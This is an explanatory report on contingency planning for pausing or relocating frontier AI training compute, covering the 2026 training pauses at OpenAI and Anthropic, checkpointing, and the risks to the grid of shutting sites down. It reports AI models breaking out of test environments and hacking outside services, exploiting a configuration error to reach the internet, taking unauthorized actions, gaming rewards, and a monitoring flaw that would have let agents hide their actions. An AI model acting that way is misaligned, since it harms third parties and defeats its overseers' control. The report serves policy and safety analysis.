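# Contingency planning for pausing or relocating frontier AI training compute

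## What is frontier training compute, and why plan in advance to stop or move it?

Frontier training compute is the hardware on which companies train the most capable AI models. It consists of hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, the network that links them, and the buildings and power supply that keep them running. ("Compute" can also mean the amount of calculation such hardware performs.) A small number of companies, most of them American, own or rent the largest sites. During 2026, several of these companies' leaders and more than a thousand of their employees argued that the world may at some point need to slow or stop this training temporarily, and that somebody should plan how to do so in advance. Contingency planning also covers moving the training elsewhere. US President Donald Trump and others reject any slowdown.

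### From chip to power supply

Frontier training compute is built from AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple multiplications at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, measures capacity in "H100 equivalents". One unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, so a newer chip counts for more than one.

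Chips sit in racks, which are cabinets roughly the size of a large refrigerator. One common Nvidia design puts 72 chips in a rack and joins them with links so fast that they behave almost like one big processor. Such a rack draws about 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Cables and switches connect the racks across a hall, and sometimes the halls across a site, to form a training cluster, which is a large group of chips that can train one model together.

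Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, shows the scale of frontier training compute. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened it in January 2026 with about 550,000 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*. With 72 chips per rack, that is about 7,600 racks. The site needs around one gigawatt of power, and the company added gas turbines to supply it and large batteries to absorb peaks in demand.

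By November 2026 the largest site by power was the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity because it does more computation per watt than New Carlisle. It has about 1.11 million H100 equivalents, a figure from Epoch AI that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

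Announced capacity is a poor guide for planners. In January Musk said that Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to IT power, which would put the whole site at 1.1 to 1.4 gigawatts in November, seven months after Musk's date. Even so, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a plan written around today's largest site could face one twice as large within seven months.

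A plan that covered only the well-known, very large data centers would also miss a lot of compute. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, leaving more than half elsewhere.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Each chip handles part of the model or the data, and the chips must exchange results at every step. Training therefore depends heavily on the network connecting them, and one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which they can resume the run.

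Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing software. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. RL and related methods may now account for much of the progress at the frontier. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes recent capabilities mostly to longer training of this kind on older clusters. If he is right, a pause that covered only new pretraining runs at the newest sites would leave much of that progress unaffected.

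Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The model's weights stay fixed, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a company can spread inference across many sites.

The same chips usually serve all three because all three use nearly the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers. RL also includes inference, since the model has to produce its attempts before they can be scored. An owner can therefore switch a hall from training to serving customers largely by changing the software. This lowers the cost of a pause, because the owner can keep earning money from the hardware. It also makes a pause harder to check, because a busy data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training models or serving customers.

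### Pause, staged shutdown, relocation and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training, with conditions for resuming. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter signed by Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others. They called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to The Indian Express.

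In a staged shutdown, the operator stops work in a set order, from single workloads to whole sites. An operator might end the small experiments on the first day, save a checkpoint and halt the main run on the second, and cut power to the training halls a week later, while keeping a separate hall running to serve customers.

Relocation means moving a training job, the chips themselves, or planned new capacity to another site. In the simplest case, a company moves only the job, copying a checkpoint from a cluster in Tennessee to one in Norway and resuming the run there. The company does not have to own the destination. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, which its competitor SpaceXAI owns.

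Pacing means slowing frontier development at chosen capability levels without stopping all training. Under one such rule, a company could train a more capable model only after outside evaluators had confirmed the safeguards on its current model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

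People use this last word to mean different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls it vague and proposes a narrower version. Under IFP's version, analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Once a company crossed that threshold, it would have incentives to shift chips and staff from that research to serving existing models, building applications or making further automation safer. Every chip could stay switched on. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter on pacing, expects a "paced" frontier to move much faster than today's. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026 and told them to pause AI development now.

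### The case for preparing early

The main argument for planning ahead is that a decision to stop can come faster than people can prepare for it. OpenAI's 2026 pause in training its GPT-6 Astra model lasted just over two weeks. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He also saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

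Even at record speed, building a new site takes longer than that sort of decision allows. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, and Colossus 2 opened about ten months after work began in March 2025, according to La Opinión's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume tanta energía electrica* (2026). Verification, or checking that a party is doing what it declared or agreed to do, would probably take even longer to set up, because much of the equipment does not yet exist in usable form. IFP wants the US government and industry to start on prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data center, none of which could be improvised in the weeks after an alarming incident.

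*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May, and warned that AI able to build its own successors could raise the risk of humans losing control. A pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. There would also have to be rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance, but added that such regimes took decades to build and that there isn't that much time with AI. Anthropic said it expected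 to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. It asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no promises on their companies' behalf. Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, when it had 1,224 signatures. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. An early count found 546 signers at Anthropic, around a tenth of its staff, compared with 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI's absence conspicuous.

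Both appeals assume that no company can usefully stop alone. Anthropic holds that a lone pause mainly changes who leads. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. He thinks the situation has become dangerous enough that stopping is rational for each lab individually, and that the first to stop makes it easier for the next. This dispute partly determines how much a pause depends on verification, because if Irving is right, a lab can stop before inspectors are ready.

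IFP makes a more cautious case, which may persuade people who doubt the danger. It finds real evidence that AI is taking over AI research, but says the resulting acceleration and risks are much less well understood. It still favors preparing, as long as the measures cost little or would be useful even if the risks never appear. Part of its reasoning is that after a serious incident, an unprepared government might impose a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centers, that would also block useful work.

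### The case against

The most influential objection concerns China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On September 26, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes" and rejected joint work with China on the technology because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Beijing showed no enthusiasm for a slowdown either, and its foreign ministry criticized fear-driven calls to curb AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

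The American lead in hardware is large. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A lead of that size suggests that a short American slowdown would not give China the advantage in computing capacity, but it is also a lead that Trump does not want to give up. Comparing two sites is not conclusive, since it leaves out the rest of each country's chips and the quality of its research.

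Some advocates of pacing share part of the worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down, negotiate with China and keep the controls on chip exports. The White House has accepted some safety measures. It agreed with China on an incident hotline, and on September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists no slowdown among the terms.

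Other critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, and said fear of lawsuits also lay behind the call. Outlook Business reported in June that the AI researcher Gary Marcus had told readers Anthropic did not really want a pause and was performing for its coming stock market listing. The timing gives the charge some support. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic filed confidentially for the listing three days before it published its appeal, and released two new models five days after.

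The Fudan analysts treat those releases as a contradiction. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic had asked for an option to stop and had never offered to stop alone. Their complaint that the company's own commitment was vague is harder to dismiss. Sacks was blunter in September, saying that a company frightened by its unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. Irving's view on this point is close to his, though the two presumably agree on little else about AI.

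Self-interested speakers can still be right that verification tools are needed, but their motives matter more when someone has to write the rules. Analysts cited in the Fudan paper expect a pause to raise barriers for new entrants and so prolong Anthropic's advantage. A capability threshold set just above the leading companies' current models could have that effect even if everyone involved meant well.

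## What happened when AI companies paused their own training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back only part of their training in 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. These cases show that a company can stop selected work and restart it in an orderly way. They are much weaker evidence that competitors could stop together, or that outsiders could tell whether they had.

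### OpenAI's pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. This first response was narrower than a training pause. The company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, and engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

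A second trigger followed on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model is dangerous during training as well as after release, because it may be able to defeat the barriers around its training environment.

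The pause centered on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model often runs code and uses tools, sometimes with a route to internal networks. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold with no end date, but smaller runs and evaluations went ahead to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behavior.

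Many other Astra workloads also stayed off until engineers had moved them to better isolated environments. The engineers first moved safety work and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. This order is sensible for any staged restart, since that research has to supply the evidence for restarting everything else.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping work at short notice. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false, and if they can't, they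 are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause.

In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Beatrice Nolan of Fortune described this last step as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own text leaves the decision to staff. The rule is still probably the part of the episode most worth copying, because work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, and nobody has to make the case for stopping.

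OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. In *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath pointed out that this percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to all the company's internal inference. If OpenAI monitored half of its internal inference, for example, the monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

OpenAI had delayed releases before, holding back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and testing GPT-4 for seven months. But according to *OpenAI paces the frontier*, in the newsletter mtslive, OpenAI had never announced limits on further training until August. Sam Altman, its chief executive, implied that the limits might not affect Astra's release.

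### How OpenAI resumed

In August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but it named no measurable test. Altman told Heath the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment".

A second incident interrupted the work in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, blocked internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. The company described these events on October 23 in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

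The stated reasons for resuming were therefore about security. OpenAI had put its largest run on hold in August over alignment, but Reuters reported no new alignment finding and did not say whether that run had restarted. It may well have, since OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the August condition had been met.

Earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had found problems with OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review of its internal systems. They reported on October 22 that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The 30-minute rule would not have helped, because the 30 minutes begin with an alert and there would have been none. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting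 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had stopped smaller pieces of work throughout the year. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model, which had started gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the company also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

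All of this comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, after most RL had resumed. Madison Mills and Sam Sabin of Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

The larger step came in the autumn, when Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus of October 26 that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month. It said it did this to protect the model's weights from theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*. Dario Amodei announced the delay more prominently on November 30 in his second essay on pacing, where he put it at six weeks or more, from November to January, and named better alignment as a second purpose.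 An Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Delaying the start of a training run is the easiest kind of pause to carry out, because the company has no running job to interrupt and no weights from that run to protect from theft.

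Anthropic also moved staff to the work the delay was meant to allow. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that dozens of people moved from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), from a small Russian-language site, puts the number at more than 100. It adds that the company had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities and was introducing isolated clusters to protect data. These figures may partly overlap with an earlier effort, begun in April, in which, by Anthropic's own count, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

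Much other work continued, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. However, it put the general release of newer frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Press accounts of the November announcement mention no new limit on RL, the training stage that Samuel Hammond credits with most of the recent gains.

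Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's review of Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks would mean losing about three months of progress at the previous year's pace. The real loss is probably smaller, because only one part of the work stopped.

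### The two pauses compared

| | OpenAI, from August | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July break-out, then signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | No incident; a precaution to improve the security of the weights and alignment |
| Scope | RL on the latest models, the largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads | The start of pretraining for the next model |
| Length | Two weeks for RL on the latest models; open-ended for the largest run | At least six weeks |
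| Test for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress by January |
| Outside checking | METR and Redwood Research reviewed internal systems but had not verified the fixes | METR reviewed the pace of development, and outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the dates |

For planning, the most important difference between the two pauses is what triggered them. OpenAI had to interrupt live work and sort through it under pressure, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. Anthropic could choose its date, so it had time to reassign people and find another use for its chips.

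Neither company published a test for resuming that an outsider could apply. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this flexibility in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that pacing, whether voluntary or forced, means giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than setting a fixed delay. She is right that six weeks has no special significance. But "enough time" depends on who judges it, and Axios reported that several senior OpenAI safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

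### Do they show that a pause is practicable?

Some people in the industry thought so. After the summer announcements, Roon, an account that many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

The commercial evidence is limited but encouraging. In August, Heath thought investors would almost certainly have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay in an essay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. The essay may have had little to do with the rise. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out, index funds had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close. Still, investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

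Each company chose terms acceptable to it. OpenAI decided which runs were too dangerous, and Anthropic decided when to start and what would count as ready. A pause imposed by another party would not come at a convenient time, and it might cover the work a company most wanted to continue. The 2026 cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave under an imposed pause.

Competitors also carried on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL during the summer, but they did so in response to separate incidents and without any agreement. The forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes a statement in which Altman said that the whole field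 would have to coordinate on safety standards, and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Geoffrey Irving's hope that the first lab to stop would make it easier for the next has only weak support so far. Companies adopted each other's safety promises fairly quickly, but Google did not follow the others in pausing training.

Outsiders could not confirm the pauses either. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after most of the work had restarted. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the delayed pretraining, and that nobody will see the day training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides a modest check, but only on what companies that sell shares to the public choose to state.

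In its August text, Anthropic distinguished pacing inside a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which has to be "legible and verifiable". The 2026 pauses were all of the first kind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

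### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In his first essay, on September 12, Amodei proposed addressing the problem of checking by putting outsiders inside the companies. He argued that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. Current models, he wrote, provide plenty of evidence about it, and even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

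Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside each frontier company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

Embedded evaluators would work for an outside organization such as METR but have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. During a delay like Anthropic's, an evaluator who could see the list of jobs on the training clusters could confirm that no large pretraining run had begun. Amodei wanted this because, although Anthropic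 already publishes hundreds of pages of reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

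The second essay turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Anthropic already applies a mild version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors. Amodei would like Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

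The 14-day rule shows why evaluators would be useful. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The distinction is often unclear, since better software for finding faults in a training run, for instance, would help with both. An evaluator who could read the project descriptions could at least dispute doubtful cases.

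The early results are mixed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's reviews have produced unflattering findings, including the monitoring flaw at OpenAI and the doubled pace at Anthropic. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody can act on a bad result.

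By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded the AI video company Argil, believes Amodei gives too little thought to who would control the officials holding such power. He also shares David Sacks's worry about regulatory capture.

Evaluators of this kind could probably determine whether Anthropic really waited until January if they saw all of its clusters. They would be much less likely to reassure a rival government, which would have to trust people it had not chosen, working inside a foreign company with that company's permission.

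## How is a large training run stopped and a data center powered down?

A company can stop a large training run within minutes and lose very little work, because hardware failures already interrupt such runs every few hours. Powering down the site takes longer, mainly because the electricity grid may not safely absorb the sudden loss of so much demand. Most of the cost comes later, while the owner keeps paying for idle chips.

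### The order of a staged shutdown

A sensible sequence starts with the steps that are easiest to undo. For a one-gigawatt site, it might run as follows, although the later times are guesses because sites of this size are new.

| Step | Rough time | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new jobs | Minutes | Reopening the queue |
| Save a checkpoint | Up to a few minutes | Nothing, since training can continue |
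| Halt the run | Seconds | Reloading the checkpoint and reconnecting the chips, probably within an hour |
| Seal the saved state | Hours to days | Agreement from everyone who holds a key |
| Stop inference, if the plan calls for it | Minutes to hours | Reloading the models and winning back customers |
| Cut power to the chips | About two hours under a strict grid limit | Hours to days of gradual power-up and testing |
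| Shut down cooling | Hours | Possibly days of refilling and leak checks, if staff drained the system |

Besides closing the job queue, engineers need to turn off automatic restarts. Otherwise, the scheduling software may treat a deliberately halted run as a crash and start it again. Large clusters often restart failed jobs automatically, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a pretraining run with 504 GPUs, analyzes chains of such retries.

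In an emergency, the operator can halt the run without saving a new checkpoint. This loses only the work done since the last automatic save, which matters little if the model is attacking the systems around it.

Up to this point the company can resume within about an hour, so a halt alone gives other parties little assurance. Sealing the saved state gives them more. Staff copy the checkpoint to storage that has no connection to the cluster, encrypt it, and record a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company and an outside evaluator each hold part of the key, neither can open that copy alone. Finding all the other copies is harder, and the search has to include earlier checkpoints, since one from the previous day is almost as useful as the latest. Deleting all the checkpoints would be the only irreversible step. It would force the company to repeat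 what may be months of training, which is hard to justify in a pause that everyone expects to end.

Whether to stop inference depends on the reason for the pause. A company worried about its next model can keep serving customers with the current ones. But if the concern is that a finished model can break into other systems, the danger remains as long as that model is running.

Operators shut down the cooling last because the racks stay hot for a while after the power is cut, and any hall still running needs it. During a short pause, it probably makes sense to keep the pumps running slowly, since standing coolant can corrode pipes or, in a cold climate, freeze.

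### Checkpoint size and restart

A checkpoint has to contain more than the model's weights. Most training methods also keep an optimizer state, a set of running averages that determine how far to adjust each weight at the next step. In a common arrangement, each parameter, or weight, takes up 14 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight,
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy,
- 8 bytes for two running averages.

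At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 14 terabytes. The largest hard drives on sale can hold that much. The working weights alone, which are enough to run the finished model, take up 2 terabytes.

Saving 14 terabytes is quick because thousands of chips each write their own share. If the storage system accepts 100 gigabytes per second, the save takes 140 seconds. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) got the whole process below 10 seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, the largest of these would take up 560 gigabytes, and at the same speed a trillion-parameter model would take about four minutes to save. The storage network is often the bottleneck, and it tends to have less capacity than the network that links the chips for training.

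Companies save checkpoints often because their hardware fails often. Frontier companies publish little about their current runs, so the best figures come from older ones. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and *MoFa* (2025) cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of that run, or about one every three hours. After each failure, the software isolated the fault and resumed training from the most recent checkpoint. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes another large run that restarted more than 105 times and never ran for longer than 2.8 days without a restart. It also reports that Google's engineers took an in-memory snapshot of PaLM every ten minutes and saved the full parameters less often.

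Saving more often slows training but reduces the work that must be repeated after each failure. *Checkmate* (2025) works out this trade-off for Llama 3. With conventional software, the best interval was every 32 training steps, probably a few minutes. Saving and repeated work together still wasted more than 300,000 GPU-hours, or around 1.4% of the roughly 21 million GPU-hours that 16,384 chips provide in 54 days.

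Restarting takes longer than saving. The chips first have to re-establish the groups in which they exchange results, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a measurement of up to 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, for 2,048 GPUs. Each chip then loads its part of the checkpoint, which takes tens of seconds. A cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips might need longer, although its owner would have a strong reason to speed this up, because breakdowns force frequent restarts. *FFTrainer* puts the chance of a breakdown in any three hours at 91% for a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs, counting only failures of the GPUs themselves.

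A company ordered to stop therefore has no good engineering reason to ask for days of notice to protect its training run, though it may well need that time for its customers or for the grid.

### How a sudden stop disturbs the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, the generators briefly spin too fast and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (50 in much of the world). Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, protective devices disconnect equipment, possibly including power plants, and one disconnection can set off others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, warns of such cascading outages in *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026).

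Training is a difficult electrical load because so many chips work in sync. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) notes that a training server averages 70 to 80% of its maximum power for months, but that its draw can jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, at the same moment as every other server on the job. When a single pretraining job occupies most of a cluster, halting it removes most of the site's computing load at once.

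NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the best-documented sudden loss of data center load, which happened in Virginia on July 10, 2024. A surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The fault and the automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Some nearby data centers had controls that count such dips and typically switch the site to backup power after three in a minute. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third dip, and the total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours because staff have to reconnect the sites by hand.

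The grid withstood the disturbance. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes, and voltage rose to 7% above nominal before operators brought it down. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centers grew. It also pointed out that reconnecting so much load too quickly could cause problems, so the risk to the grid applies to ending a pause as much as to starting one.

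A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, a line fault caused data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts to switch to backup power. The resulting jump in voltage pushed a second group off the grid, for a combined loss of about 3,800 megawatts. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) adds that the frequency spike was visible across the whole eastern grid and that recovery took longer than usual.

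In all three cases the data centers switched to their own power supplies, but a deliberate shutdown would affect the grid in the same way. A single one-gigawatt site that cut its power abruptly would cause a smaller shock than any of the three. PJM was supplying about 100,000 megawatts on that July morning and probably could have absorbed the loss of one such site. A coordinated pause is more dangerous, because four such sites in one region stopping at the same minute would exceed the 2026 record. An agreement should therefore give each region a window of several hours and let grid operators decide the order in which sites shut down.

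### Rules on ride-through and ramping

Until 2026, no mandatory federal reliability standard applied directly to data centers. On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file the first ones by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). A draft standard covers computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

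Much of this work concerns ride-through, in which a site stays connected during a brief disturbance. PJM does not expect NERC's national ride-through requirements until 2027. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) presents a version for PJM's own region. Under it, a data center may reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip but must return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Texas has already approved a similar rule, with exemptions for sites that were running by November 14, 2025.

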